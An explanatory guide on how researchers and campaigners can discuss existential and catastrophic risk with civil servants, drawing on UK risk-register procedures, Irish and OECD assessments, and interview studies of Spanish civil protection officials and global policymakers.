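# How to talk to civil servants about existential risk, using the way governments already manage risk

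## Who the officials are and how governments manage risk

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of death or ruin across much of humanity, such as a pandemic that kills several hundred million people. An existential risk is worse because it threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most recent campaigning on existential risk is about loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI), where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system and, in the worst case, never regain that ability. The same hazard can pose both kinds of risk. A nuclear war might kill a billion people and leave the survivors able to rebuild, or the survivors might never recover.

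Researchers and campaigners who want governments to prepare for existential risks have to explain them to officials who spend their time on floods, power cuts, hospital capacity and budgets. Many governments already decide which disasters deserve attention through a national risk assessment, a regular exercise in which officials list possible emergencies and rate the likelihood and impact of each. This list is called a risk register, and it often has a public version. To use this process, researchers and campaigners need to know who takes part in it and what each participant has the power to do.

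### Officials, ministers, legislators and their staff

"Policymaker" can mean anyone who shapes public policy, which includes people with very different jobs. The table shows how these jobs differ in the UK, whose government publishes its risk procedures in unusual detail.

| Group | What they can decide | What they can say in public | A sensible request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Civil servants (officials) | How to analyse a risk, what advice goes to the minister, how to run a programme within its budget | Facts and existing government policy; their own opinions on policy stay private | Look at a scenario, meet an expert, add evidence to an assessment |
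| Ministers | Policy and priorities, within what the Cabinet and the Treasury will agree to | The government's position, which they also defend in Parliament | Make a department responsible for a risk, fund a programme |
| Legislators | How to vote, what to raise in debate, what their committee investigates | Almost anything, including criticism of their own party | Question a minister, sign a letter, propose an amendment |
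| Legislative staff | Formally very little; in practice, much of what their employer reads and whom their employer meets | Little in their own name | Pass on a briefing, suggest a witness or a question |

Civil servants are permanent, unelected officials who serve whichever party wins. They usually write the risk assessment, and ministers put their names to it. For example, Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, presented the latest National Risk Register to Parliament when the government published it on 14 July 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, 2026).

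Legislators work from outside the departments. In April 2026 the Green MP Siân Berry and three other MPs wrote to two committee chairs and a Cabinet Office minister. Berry (2026), in *Calling for changes to the national risk register*, explains that they wanted the register to include risks from the country's lack of "digital sovereignty", meaning control over the technology it depends on. No civil servant could have published that letter, but the MPs could not change the register themselves. Committees have more weight than single members, but they can't make the changes they ask for either. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee called for a Cabinet minister whose only job is resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of shock) and a Chief Resilience Officer at the top civil service grade. The committee's *Government must act urgently to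 prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) puts these first among its recommendations, but only the Prime Minister can appoint a Cabinet minister. A clerk, a policy analyst and an operations officer supported the committee's inquiry. In a team of three, one person's reading can have a large effect on which evidence the members see.

Because of these differences, advice drawn from one group may fail with another. A legislator needs votes and public attention, so fifty letters from constituents, or the chance to lead on a new issue, can matter a lot. An official gains nothing from either. Asking a legislator to declare that AI could cause human extinction is an ordinary political request, but an official who made that declaration would be breaking the rules of the job. Officials also have to write down their reasons, which colleagues in finance, legal and audit teams will scrutinize, so a story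 that persuades a legislator in a ten-minute meeting may give an official nothing to put in the file. A forty-page technical annex can be just what an official needs, but a legislator's assistant may never open it.

Legislators are also easier to study because their votes, speeches and signatures are public, so evidence about "policymakers" is often evidence about legislators. The table does not apply exactly to other countries. In the United States, for instance, political appointees fill the upper layers of each department and usually leave with the president.

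### How the UK assesses national risks

The UK's National Security Risk Assessment is classified, but the government publishes a version of it called the National Risk Register. The latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), is for "risk and resilience practitioners", including businesses and voluntary organisations. It contains 95 risks, of which 87 stand alone and 8 are linked scenarios. The COBR Directorate, a Cabinet Office unit named after the government's crisis committee, has led the whole system since 2025.

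Officials start by collecting candidate risks, consulting experts across the UK and devolved governments, the scientific community and independent practitioners. A document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) describes an older version of the procedure in more detail. A department or agency that wanted to add a risk had to write a rationale with references to original sources. A cross-government steering group then considered whether the scenario had consequences that no other entry captured, and whether it was significantly more likely than entries with similar consequences. The group also considered where the scenario would probably appear on the final chart and how adding it would affect planning. Candidates that fell short were put under review.

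Under that procedure, the proposal came from a department, so a campaigner first had to persuade an official to make it. Even a terrifying scenario did not qualify if its consequences duplicated those of an entry already on the list. The UK government still applies this principle. Its *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) explains that the assessment aims for a representative set of risks rather than a complete one, so that planners can prepare for consequences common to many kinds of disaster.

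Recent events also strongly influence the list. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) traces a new entry on "digital resilience failure" to the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, and a new entry on cyber attacks against water companies to reported attacks on them. It also cites lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal for the entry on national power failure.

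Each risk then needs a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the guide defines as the worst plausible version of the risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". For river flooding, this is a two-week event in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. For a pandemic, it is a disease caused by an unknown pathogen ("disease X"), with up to half the population falling ill. The choice of scenario matters because all later judgements are about that scenario rather than the hazard in general. Until 2023, the published pandemic scenario assumed an illness like influenza. After Covid-19, the government widened its approach to cover all five routes by which diseases spread, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026).

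Assessors then rate how likely each scenario is. For accidents and natural hazards, they estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks such as terrorism, they use two years because those threats change faster, and they base the estimate on the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability. They place both kinds of estimate on the same scale from 1 to 5.

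Impact is also rated from 1 to 5 and covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. According to the 2025 edition, assessors score each dimension from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into one number. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences across the seven dimensions drive that number. The likelihood bands below come from the 2026 guide, and the examples of deaths and costs come from the 2025 edition.

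| Score | Likelihood within the two- or five-year window | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

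The two scales are independent, so a risk can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. At least one impact band seems unchanged in the 2026 register. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a "moderate" rating still means up to 200 deaths and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

The impact and likelihood labels can easily mislead a newcomer. "Catastrophic" starts at about a thousand deaths, several orders of magnitude below what researchers mean by a global catastrophe, and the top band has no upper limit. A pandemic has a 5–25% chance, which the 2026 guide labels "High". The yardstick that British intelligence analysts use, printed beside the scale in the 2025 edition, labels the same range "highly unlikely". Each label is correct in its own system, and an official may have either in mind, so it is clearer to give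 the probability as a number, with the period it covers.

Assessors score likelihood over five years for accidents and natural hazards but over two years for attacks, so a flood and a terrorist attack with the same score can have quite different yearly odds. If the yearly chance is steady, 5–25% over five years is roughly 1–6% a year. The bottom band covers accidents and natural hazards with a yearly chance below about 1 in 2,500, but for attacks the cut-off is about 1 in 1,000. Each likelihood band is about five times as high as the one before, so moving a risk up one point is a large claim. Assessors mainly score harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

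Panels of technical and scientific experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the department's work, looking for gaps in the evidence and inconsistent scoring. Every score gets a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside factors that could change the result. The public register shows this uncertainty as lines extending from each risk's dot on the chart.

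That chart is the risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact along the other. Officials use it to compare different kinds of risk, such as a heatwave and a cyber attack, and to decide which to plan for first. In 2026 a pandemic is rated catastrophic, with a likelihood of 4. National power failure is also rated catastrophic, but with a much lower likelihood. For the most sensitive risks, the public version shows a group of related scenarios as one dot at their average position, so an official with access to the classified assessment may be working from different information than the campaigner they are meeting.

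Each risk also needs a risk owner, who answers for it. The UK assigns the owner before the risk is scored, because the owner does the scoring, although textbook diagrams often put this step afterwards. The department that deals with a subject day to day becomes the "lead government department" for its emergencies. It identifies and assesses the serious risks in its field, and then has to make sure that plans for response and recovery exist. This model works badly for a risk that falls between departments or touches all of them a little.

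The government plans mainly for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or a loss of electricity. It therefore maintains general capabilities, including stockpiles and expert response teams, and adds specific plans where a risk needs them. Much of the response happens locally. England has 38 Local Resilience Forums, which bring together the emergency services and other responders and keep their own risk registers.

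Officials test the plans in exercises. The Cabinet Office reports that the government has recently run the largest national pandemic exercise in the country's history. Officials then update the risk assessment with lessons from exercises, real emergencies and public inquiries. Until recently they did this on a fixed cycle of a few years, but since the 2025 edition they have been able to reassess a risk whenever the evidence changes.

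Scores can change a lot as a result. Water infrastructure failure moved from the lowest impact row of the matrix in 2025 to the highest in 2026, because further analysis indicated "much more significant effects on essential services" than the government had expected. No British disaster forced that change, so it is a useful precedent for anyone who hopes to shift an official assessment with better analysis.

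The register covers acute risks, distinct events that call for an emergency response. Chronic risks wear down the economy, security or way of life over years, and the UK government covers them separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It includes both climate change and the effects of AI for now, although risk owners must also show how chronic risks feed into acute ones.

### Ireland, the OECD and other recent assessments

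Ireland splits the work differently, with two assessments that share a name. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries that reviews its members' policies, compares them in *Managing Emerging Critical Risks*. The department of the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, leads the strategic assessment, which has come out almost every year since 2014 and is meant to get the public and policymakers discussing what might go wrong. Officials draft a list of risks, open it to public consultation and check it against the World Economic Forum's annual report on global risks. The Irish government's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) lists 24 risks identified this way, including housing, the future of the EU, and "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies".

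The Department of Defence runs the emergency assessment on a three-year cycle. Expert groups rate familiar risks on a matrix of probability and impact, much as in the UK, and the results guide the departments that would lead in an emergency. The top four risks are a pandemic, a cyber attack, antibiotic-resistant infections, and disruption to critical supply chains. To get a risk into the strategic assessment, a campaigner needs little more than a good argument that it deserves discussion, and any member of the public can respond to the consultation. Getting a risk into the emergency assessment is harder, but that is the one that leads to plans.

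The OECD studied Ireland to test its framework for emerging critical risks (roughly, serious risks too new or changeable for past records to establish how likely they are). The framework covers how well a government spots such risks, assesses them and shares what it learns. Its criteria include horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of trouble), structured consultation and a method for setting priorities. Ireland did very well on spotting risks and somewhat less well on assessing them.

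The OECD's two criticisms apply well beyond Ireland. Expert groups looked for emerging risks within their own specialisms, so they could all miss a risk that cuts across fields. The emergency assessment also defined emerging risks as "not yet ready for full risk assessment". The OECD thought this confused "emerging" with "delayed" and could leave a critical risk unassessed. One Irish public servant told the reviewers that horizon scanning was not yet routine across departments. The OECD also thought that planning and exercises for emerging risks could be improved.

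Latvia's State Chancellery has prepared a National Risk Catalogue of 48 threats, as the country's National Security Law requires. The catalogue deliberately includes emerging risks and several threats with low probability and high impact. In the United States, the National Risk Index of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) shows communities their level of risk from natural disasters. In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Disaster Risk*, which calls for improvements to the index. Because the index compares places by their exposure to natural disasters, it has no obvious category for an AI system that escapes human control.

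Another American project, the RAND research institute's report *What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?* (Roberts, 2026), is closer to the subject. It identifies eight factors that can help emergency managers recognise early that an incident may become a catastrophe, and suggests diagnostic questions for them to use in planning and during the event. Its premise is that catastrophes differ from other disasters, and that people who handle ordinary disasters well may need separate preparation for catastrophes.

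### Why this machinery might serve as a bridge

Because of these procedures, some officials already think about rare and severe events as part of their jobs. The British register has a band for scenarios with less than a 0.2% chance of happening in the window, and it includes entries for a nuclear miscalculation between other countries and for a pathogen that nobody has identified. An official who works on such entries does not need persuading that an event can be unlikely, unprecedented and still worth preparing for. A campaigner can therefore go straight to discussing whether a particular risk belongs in the assessment, in what scenario and under which department. The official can also use the procedure to follow up after the meeting, for example by checking a scenario or asking for an expert review.

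Putting a risk on the list may not change what departments do about it. *Risk management in government* (November 2026), from the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, found that most of the recent progress in British departments had been in tools, frameworks and processes. The use of risk information in decisions and the handling of risks that cross organisational boundaries both varied widely. *Are we ready?*, published the same week by the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, criticised resilience plans for dealing with one emergency at a time and neglecting emergencies that strike together or set each other off. Global catastrophes would very likely involve such combinations.

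A risk can be rated highly on the national register and still be missing from an organisation's own. NHS England's *Risk management* records that in March 2026 the organisation's board asked how its preparedness work corresponded to its risk registers. Cyber risk was on the main register but pandemic risk was not, although a pandemic is among the country's highest-rated risks. The explanation was that the national register covers risks to the whole country, while NHS England's registers cover risks to the organisation. An official who mentions "the risk register" may mean either kind, so it helps to ask which.

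## Learning how officials see risk before presenting yours

Before presenting an existential risk to officials, a campaigner can interview them about the risks they already manage. Three researchers did this in Spain in 2021: Jaime Sevilla of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Juan García of the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, and Ángela María Aristizábal of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They hoped to connect Spanish civil servants with researchers on global catastrophic risk and eventually to see plans for dangers such as nuclear war, AI and a breakdown of the food supply. Sevilla (2021) explains in *Improving the Public Management of Global Catastrophic Risks in Spain* that they picked Spain because they shared a language and a culture with its officials, and because few people in their field worked outside the UK and the US. Covid-19 had also made governments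 more interested in preparing for disasters.

### How the researchers reached the officials

García, Sevilla and Aristizabal started with a spreadsheet of Spanish public bodies that worked on some part of risk management. To fill it, they went through the organisation chart of every government department, looked into each subordinate body that seemed relevant, and compared notes in a weekly call. They found 66 bodies and picked the six that seemed most useful for their purposes.

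They then wrote to these organisations, explained their goals, and asked to interview directors and technical staff for an article about risk management in Spain. Some organisations did not answer at first, but the researchers got interviews at some of these through a contact at one that had replied. They recommend writing to several people in several organisations at once, so that at least one is likely to reply, and looking for names on LinkedIn and official websites as well as through introductions.

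The planned article probably helped, because an official who would hesitate to advise a campaign can still explain their job to a researcher, and their organisation gets a public account of its work in return.

The six people they interviewed all worked in Spain's civil protection system, which brings together firefighters, doctors, police and other specialists in an emergency. Their full report, *Protección Civil y gestión de catástrofes en España* (Sevilla Molina, García Martínez and Aristizábal, 2021), lists all six. At national level, Leonardo Marcos González headed civil protection at the Interior Ministry, and Lieutenant Colonel Juan Esteban Rodas served in the Military Emergencies Unit. Carlos Novillo Piris and Agustín Muñoz Martín ran the emergency agencies of the Madrid region and Andalusia. Enrique López Ventura headed civil protection for the city of Madrid, and Francisco Manuel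 Pérez Costa for the city of Seville.

The English summary of *Takeaways from our interviews of Spanish Civil Protection servants* (Sevilla, García and Aristizábal, 2021) calls all six interviewees directors, but Rodas was one of the unit's officers, not its head. Muñoz took the job after a long political career in the province of Cádiz, so not all of them were career civil servants. All six dealt with emergencies for a living, and none worked on AI policy or in a finance ministry, for example.

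### The questions they asked

Sevilla passed the questions on to a researcher who was preparing similar interviews with senior policymakers in Ireland. They fall into seven groups.

| Subject | What the researchers asked | What the answers can reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions | What are your organisation's main functions? Which past operations show why it matters? | What the official is proud of, and what counts as success there |
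| Ranking of risks | Which risks do you focus on most? How did those become the priorities? How do you prevent or plan for each? | Whether the order comes from law, past disasters, expert scoring or habit |
| Foresight | What tools do you have for anticipating emergencies? Does anyone regularly look for new risks? | Whether there is any procedure for adding a new risk |
| Activation | How does an emergency response start? Who makes the key decisions? | Who has authority, and how bad things must get before they use it |
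| Unforeseen risks | What do you do about a risk that nobody planned for? What was your role during Covid-19? | How much the general plans can cover, and which risks the official regards as another department's job |
| Bottlenecks | What are you trying to improve? What gets in the way? How has risk management changed in recent years? | A problem that the official already wants to solve |
| Introductions | Which organisations do you work with, and could you introduce us? How could researchers help you make better decisions? | The next interview, and the kind of help the official would accept |

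Muñoz, in Andalusia, gave a very frank answer to the question about ranking. Muñoz's office was preparing a tsunami plan, although the disaster that best justifies one, the Lisbon earthquake, happened in the eighteenth century. Muñoz said that nobody could ignore a known danger, but that the office was doing the work mainly because civil protection rules required it. A campaigner who heard this would know that changing the rules might affect that office's work far more than a better estimate of tsunami deaths would.

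Asking officials how emergency responses are activated can reveal practices missing from an organisation chart. Formally, a request to deploy the Military Emergencies Unit goes from the region to the central government's local delegate, then to the Interior Ministry, the Defence Ministry and finally the unit. Rodas explained that the region or the emergency call centre usually contacts the unit beforehand, so that it can prepare and leave as soon as the formal order arrives.

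By asking about Covid-19, the researchers learned that the health ministry and its alert centre were responsible for pandemics. Sevilla concluded from the interviews that civil protection had done almost nothing until the government declared a state of alarm. After that it organised committees at every level of government, which Sevilla thought worked well given how little preparation there had been. The military unit had no expertise in pandemics and kept disinfecting public places after it was obvious that the virus spread through the air. The researchers could not get an interview at the alert centre, so they never heard from the body responsible for managing the global catastrophe that Spain had just lived through.

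### The advice that came with the questions

Sevilla's general advice was to learn how officials think about risk and leave your own framework aside for the first meeting. An interviewer should be friendly and spend more time on an organisation's successes than on its failures. Officials who hear criticism have to defend their employer, and are then unlikely to explain how things really work. This approach can produce a flattering picture, but the question about bottlenecks partly guards against that because it lets officials present a weakness as something they are fixing. López Ventura volunteered that reacting to emergencies was already in his service's DNA and that it had learned from the pandemic how important it is to plan ahead.

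Learning officials' vocabulary can help campaigners avoid intimidating them or asking for something they cannot grant. In Sevilla's experience, officials who heard about "global catastrophic risks" at the start felt intimidated and talked without making progress. (Whether campaigners should avoid words like "existential" and "extinction" altogether is a separate dispute.) Official terms also carry legal meanings. In Andalusia, a "special plan" deals with a risk on a closed list set by national rules, while a "specific plan" deals with a risk the region has chosen for itself, such as coastal pollution. Someone who asked Muñoz for a special plan for solar storms would have been asking for something the region could not create, whereas Muñoz would have had the power to agree to a specific plan.

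Sevilla also recommended starting with easy questions, including some that the organisation's website already answers. These put the official at ease and let the interviewer hear which concepts they use. The official's answers may also differ from the published ones. Time may be short, so it makes sense to read the website first and ask only two or three of these questions.

When the conversation reached stranger subjects, Sevilla asked for personal opinions. Spanish civil servants were wary of saying they worried about extreme food shortages when this might reflect on their organisation, but they were more willing to mention a worry of their own. An interviewer who repeats such an answer as the organisation's position could embarrass the official and end the relationship. A personal opinion also gives the official nothing to act on at work, although it may show who would be willing to read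 a paper on the subject.

Officials will want to talk about forest fires and floods, and Sevilla advised against steering them away from these. An interviewer can find common ground in how an organisation chooses among risks of any kind. In Spain, tsunamis could link familiar risks to less familiar ones, since officials there already accept that they need a plan for something that has not happened for centuries. The interviewer could ask how tsunamis got onto the list of risks, and then whether a severe solar storm could be added the same way.

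Sevilla advised interviewers to press for concrete details. If an official says that the organisation takes foresight seriously, for example, the interviewer can ask when it last added a risk, who suggested it and what happened next. Sevilla also advised repeating answers back in the interviewer's own words, so that the official can correct them. The three researchers similarly checked their written report with civil protection staff before publishing it.

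Sevilla thought the best result of an interview was a professional contact, which he valued more than the information. The Spanish researchers met officials who were glad to answer later questions, and they received invitations to official events. James Bryant interviewed many kinds of policymakers in Ireland about "humanity-ending risks", mostly during the Covid-19 pandemic. He is willing to help people who are planning such interviews, and offers to discuss "a long list of things I did wrong".

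### What the Spanish officials thought about rare disasters

The researchers found that civil protection staff believed strongly in general resilience. Their main plans are meant to work whatever the cause of the emergency, and the staff shared a sense that they had to prepare for the unforeseen. Spain had recently adopted a national plan on the same principle, the Ministerio del Interior's *Plan Estatal General de Emergencias de Protección Civil* (2020), which is meant especially for emergencies that fit no particular category or involve several risks at once. Pérez Costa said Seville had used its general plan for both a heatwave and Covid-19, neither of which had its own plan.

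When a reader asked how open the officials were to planning for global catastrophic risks, Sevilla replied that they were keen to improve their general capacity to respond but had "no patience for hypotheticals". They thought planning ahead was nearly useless for risks that do not recur. Sevilla called this a personal opinion and added that Spain's national security system and other organisations might disagree.

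Some of the officials were, however, willing to discuss hypothetical disasters, though they resisted writing a separate plan for each one. Marcos, the most senior of the six, gave the example of a solar storm that could knock out the electricity grid for a time, which he saw as a new and unpredictable risk. Marcos's directorate was also studying cascading disasters such as Fukushima, where a tsunami led to a nuclear accident. Muñoz named cyber attacks as an emerging risk and wanted to know which of them could become emergencies that threaten people's lives and property. The researchers had asked how risks would change over the coming years, so the officials could speculate without committing to anything. For solar storms, Marcos pointed to the flexible general plans and to each organisation's duty to protect itself. One high-ranking interviewee did think a specific plan was possible, but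 only as part of a coordinated European effort.

Muñoz was interested in the physical emergency that a cyber attack could cause, because that was the part the office would have to deal with. This suggests that a campaigner might bring up AI with such an official by describing an emergency it could cause, such as a long power cut. Whatever its cause, a long power cut is a less remote idea to a civil protection office than an AI system escaping human control.

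The law was another obstacle. It requires special plans for floods, earthquakes, tsunamis, volcanoes, severe weather, forest fires, accidents with hazardous substances, aviation accidents, the transport of dangerous goods, and war. The researchers could not work out why these risks had been chosen. Some are frequent, some have a long history of official management, and some are centuries old. Sevilla and colleagues wrote that changing the list would require a new law, which may be a little too pessimistic. The law, as quoted in the Madrid city council's emergency plan (Ayuntamiento de Madrid, 2023), also covers any other risks named in the Basic Standard on civil protection, which was a royal decree of 1992. Muñoz, too, said that adding a risk depended on the government changing the standard. A government can usually amend a decree without a vote in parliament, so a campaigner may have needed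 to persuade only ministers.

Regions and cities can also write their own plans. The Madrid region had added plans for pandemics and terrorist attacks, both in response to crises. Pérez Costa, with 26 years in Seville's service, said that emergency plans in Spain have historically started after a catastrophe, but that this seemed to be changing for the better. The researchers also noticed that many plans, including the one for tsunamis, followed what other countries were doing, which suggests that a foreign example may persuade a Spanish official more easily than an argument from first principles.

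Marcos estimated that about two-thirds of the directorate's effort went into preparation, and the rest was split equally between response and recovery. Sevilla had the impression that foresight and prevention seldom happened. They may have been describing the same work, because Marcos counted response plans, training and drills as preparation. Since "preparation" and "prevention" can mean different things to an official and a campaigner, it helps to ask for examples.

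General resilience plans, which are meant to work whatever the cause of an emergency, still need fire brigades, hospitals and a functioning government. They could help a country through the early stages of a global catastrophe, and perhaps stop one disaster from setting off another, but they can't help after human extinction. A campaigner who completely adopts the officials' outlook may therefore help improve flood plans without getting any action on the risk they came to discuss.

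### What became of the project

After one of the interviews, Madrid's city government invited the researchers to help update its 2014 emergency plan. In December 2021 Sevilla wrote that they would sign a collaboration agreement. But according to the researchers' interview with López Ventura, the city had already awarded the update and a study of emergency resources to Atos, a multinational digital consultancy, after a public tender.

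The Ayuntamiento de Madrid approved the new plan on 19 January 2023. Its introduction attributes the revision to a unanimous agreement among the five parties on the council, the requirements of the regional plan, and lessons from recent emergencies. It does not mention the researchers. The plan lists 19 risks, including cyber attacks, biological emergencies and the loss of essential supplies. It also includes a directory of contacts and a catalogue of resources, which fit what López Ventura had told the researchers about how hard it was to know which experts and resources to call on in a new situation. But the city had put the study of resources out to tender without the researchers, and would probably have made these additions anyway.

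The researchers were also organising a workshop with officials on two proposals, a regular assessment of new risks and a plan for disruptions to the food chain. They expected the officials to help them fit both into the way the government already worked. In February 2023 the project became an organisation, the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), which works on global risks in Spanish-speaking countries. The food proposal has a clear successor in Argentina. JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues (2023), in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*, report that ORCG wrote a chapter on extreme food catastrophes for the country's national disaster plan, and that a government commission included it in its working manual. Adding a chapter to an internal manual is a much smaller step than building a food stockpile, but officials use such documents to decide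 which scenarios to study.

The other proposal continues in ORCG's work on the OECD framework for emerging critical risks. In 2024 ORCG was writing a handbook on applying the framework. By April 2025 it was working with the delegations of Spain, Colombia, Chile and Costa Rica to put the framework into practice through workshops, exercises and plans. ORCG's reviews of 2023 and 2024 list no further work with the city of Madrid.

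Money has affected what the group could do with its contacts. In April 2025 ORCG appealed for at least $55,000 within a month, to find out whether funders wanted its work outside AI to continue. The AI work already had money, and Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer* describes a two-year grant of $212,510 for a website that gives policymakers and researchers information about AI risks. Sevilla had also taken another job in April 2022, as director of the research institute Epoch AI, according to The Org's *Jaime Sevilla*. A network of officials is only useful while someone has time to keep in touch with them, so a campaign that starts one should plan for the staff time.

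### What policymakers told Nathan and Hyams

At about the same time, Nathan and Hyams, two political scientists at the University of Warwick, carried out a more formal study, *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (2021). They interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. Some were civil servants in the UK government, the United Nations and the European Commission, and others worked for the US Congress, civil society groups or private companies. All had jobs that touched on the governance of AI or biotechnology, though not all worked on catastrophes.

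Each interview lasted 30 to 80 minutes. The interviewers asked about the person's work, the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments were dealing with them, what stood in the way, and how far the public and other affected groups should be involved. They gave the interviewees pseudonyms, labelled passages in the transcripts by idea, and grouped the labels into four themes.

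The first theme was scepticism. Interviewees in different fields and institutions already thought that existing arrangements would fail in a serious crisis, so few needed a campaigner to tell them that governments were unprepared. In early 2020, a UN policy lead on health security said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Another adviser feared in late 2019 that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after 11 September.

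Nathan and Hyams called the second theme realism, meaning awareness of the political pressures that make the problem hard. A senior epidemiologist explained that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because they protect a whole population and do not deal with discrete events. When an emergency comes, everyone treats it as an unpredictable exception. An international civil servant said that bodies like the World Bank and the World Health Organization respond to instructions from member states, the 24-hour news cycle, and rival agencies that might get a bigger budget.

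The Spanish interviews show a more everyday version of this. Rodas said that his unit's activities already filled the year, so without more resources a new priority would mean dropping an old one. Muñoz pointed out that writing and maintaining plans uses scarce resources, and that the lives they save are hard to count. An official who takes up a global catastrophic risk is therefore certain to use resources now for a benefit that may never be visible, while ignoring the risk is unlikely to bring blame unless the catastrophe happens.

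Lack of time is part of the same problem. A former government researcher told Nathan and Hyams that lawmakers were like "single parents with three jobs" and had little room to think beyond the next thing. Neither study measured how officials spend their time, but Rodas's full calendar suggests that they are short of time too.

Several interviewees distrusted ambitious new systems. The UN health policy lead thought that turf battles and expanding missions defeat any new system, "no matter what lovely system you want to create". A leading AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. According to Nathan and Hyams, this attitude was more common among people dealing with specific problems day to day. One of them, who worked on UK research policy, answered a question about future threats, then soon moved on to practical lessons from Covid-19. An official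 who changes the subject to something achievable may be offering a way to continue the conversation, though a campaigner may take it for evasion. A proposal to add one scenario to an existing exercise would suit such an official better than a proposal for a new ministry.

On the third theme, influence, interviewees thought that individuals could make a difference, especially by shaping the language of a new policy area before political positions became fixed. One had persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress to make a small wording change in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research. The member did not really care about the issue. This is evidence about legislative staff, and an official could not quietly make such a change for an outsider.

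The UN health policy lead also gave an example of two parts of a government lacking a shared vocabulary. A health ministry official asks the Treasury for money for "preparedness", and the Treasury official asks exactly what that means and what the return on the investment is. Finance officials have no standard definition of preparedness, so the health official has to supply one before anyone can calculate a return. Convincing the health official is therefore not enough. A campaigner could also find out what the finance team will ask and help prepare the answers.

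The fourth theme was governance outside government. Many interviewees were more hopeful about codes of conduct, technical standards, research funders and investors than about states. Nathan and Hyams noticed that few interviewees suggested reforming their own institutions. The interviewees also named no new individual-level obstacles, and attributed the problems to their organisations and world politics. They may be right, but people rarely volunteer that they are the obstacle. The same doubt applies to the Spanish officials, who were describing their own services.

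### How far to trust the advice

The two studies have 22 interviewees in total, all of whom chose to take part. Nathan and Hyams started with trusted contacts and asked them to suggest others, which gave them access to very senior people but probably favoured those already interested in the subject. They do not claim that their findings apply to all policymakers. The Spanish researchers warn that their broader observations are personal impressions.

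Interview conditions also affected what people said. The Spanish officials spoke on the record, with their names published next to their answers. They come across as confident in their services and keen to improve them. The people in the Warwick study had pseudonyms and were much gloomier. The two groups also worked on different risks in different institutions, so anonymity can't explain the whole difference, but a campaigner who wants to hear about failures should probably offer it.

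García and colleagues think that one member's connection to Cambridge may have made officials more willing to listen. A volunteer without a university affiliation might get fewer replies, though nobody knows how many fewer. Both sets of interviews took place around the Covid-19 pandemic, when disaster planning was getting unusual attention. They also predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they are a poor guide to what officials now think about AI.

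Sevilla and García's approach got them interviews, contacts and an invitation, which shows that it can get a campaigner a meeting with officials. They did not compare opening interviews with floods to opening them with global catastrophes, so their results don't show that another approach would have failed. The results also don't show that a friendly interview makes an official more likely to prepare for any risk.

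The advice to ask about concrete details and learn officials' vocabulary has independent support from Nathan and Hyams, who used a different method in different institutions. Their interviewees also complained about general talk, and described money and attention being lost because departments use words differently. The advice to begin with easy questions and ask for personal opinions rests only on the Spanish researchers' experience, but it takes little effort to follow, so the weak evidence is little reason to ignore it.

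A campaign group could test the rest fairly cheaply. Every Spanish municipality with more than 20,000 inhabitants must have its own civil protection team, so there are many similar offices to write to. The group could ask half of them, chosen at random, to discuss how they prioritise local risks, and ask the other half to discuss global catastrophic risks. It could then count how many in each half replied, how many agreed to a second meeting, and how many had changed a plan or an exercise a year later.

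## Choosing between plain talk of extinction and the language of resilience

Sevilla avoided the phrase "global catastrophic risks" in first meetings because Spanish officials found it intimidating. By contrast, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people at almost everything), tells British politicians that AI could cause human extinction and asks them to sign a statement containing the word. A campaigner's choice of words affects the mood of a meeting and also suggests what kind of action is needed.

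### The reasons for translating

Campaigners who avoid plain talk of extinction speak of "resilience", "extreme risks" or "tail risks" (very unlikely but very bad outcomes). They do so partly because "existential" frightens some officials and amuses others, and neither reaction leads to a useful conversation. They also want to give officials something they can use, and resilience already has staff, plans and budgets. An official can add an extreme scenario to an exercise, but the British risk register has no separate category for extinction. An official can also support better backup power for hospitals without accepting any claim about superintelligence.

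For many hazards, the milder words are more accurate. A severe solar storm, or a harvest failure on several continents, could kill vast numbers of people without coming close to killing everyone, so calling either one an extinction risk would be exaggerating.

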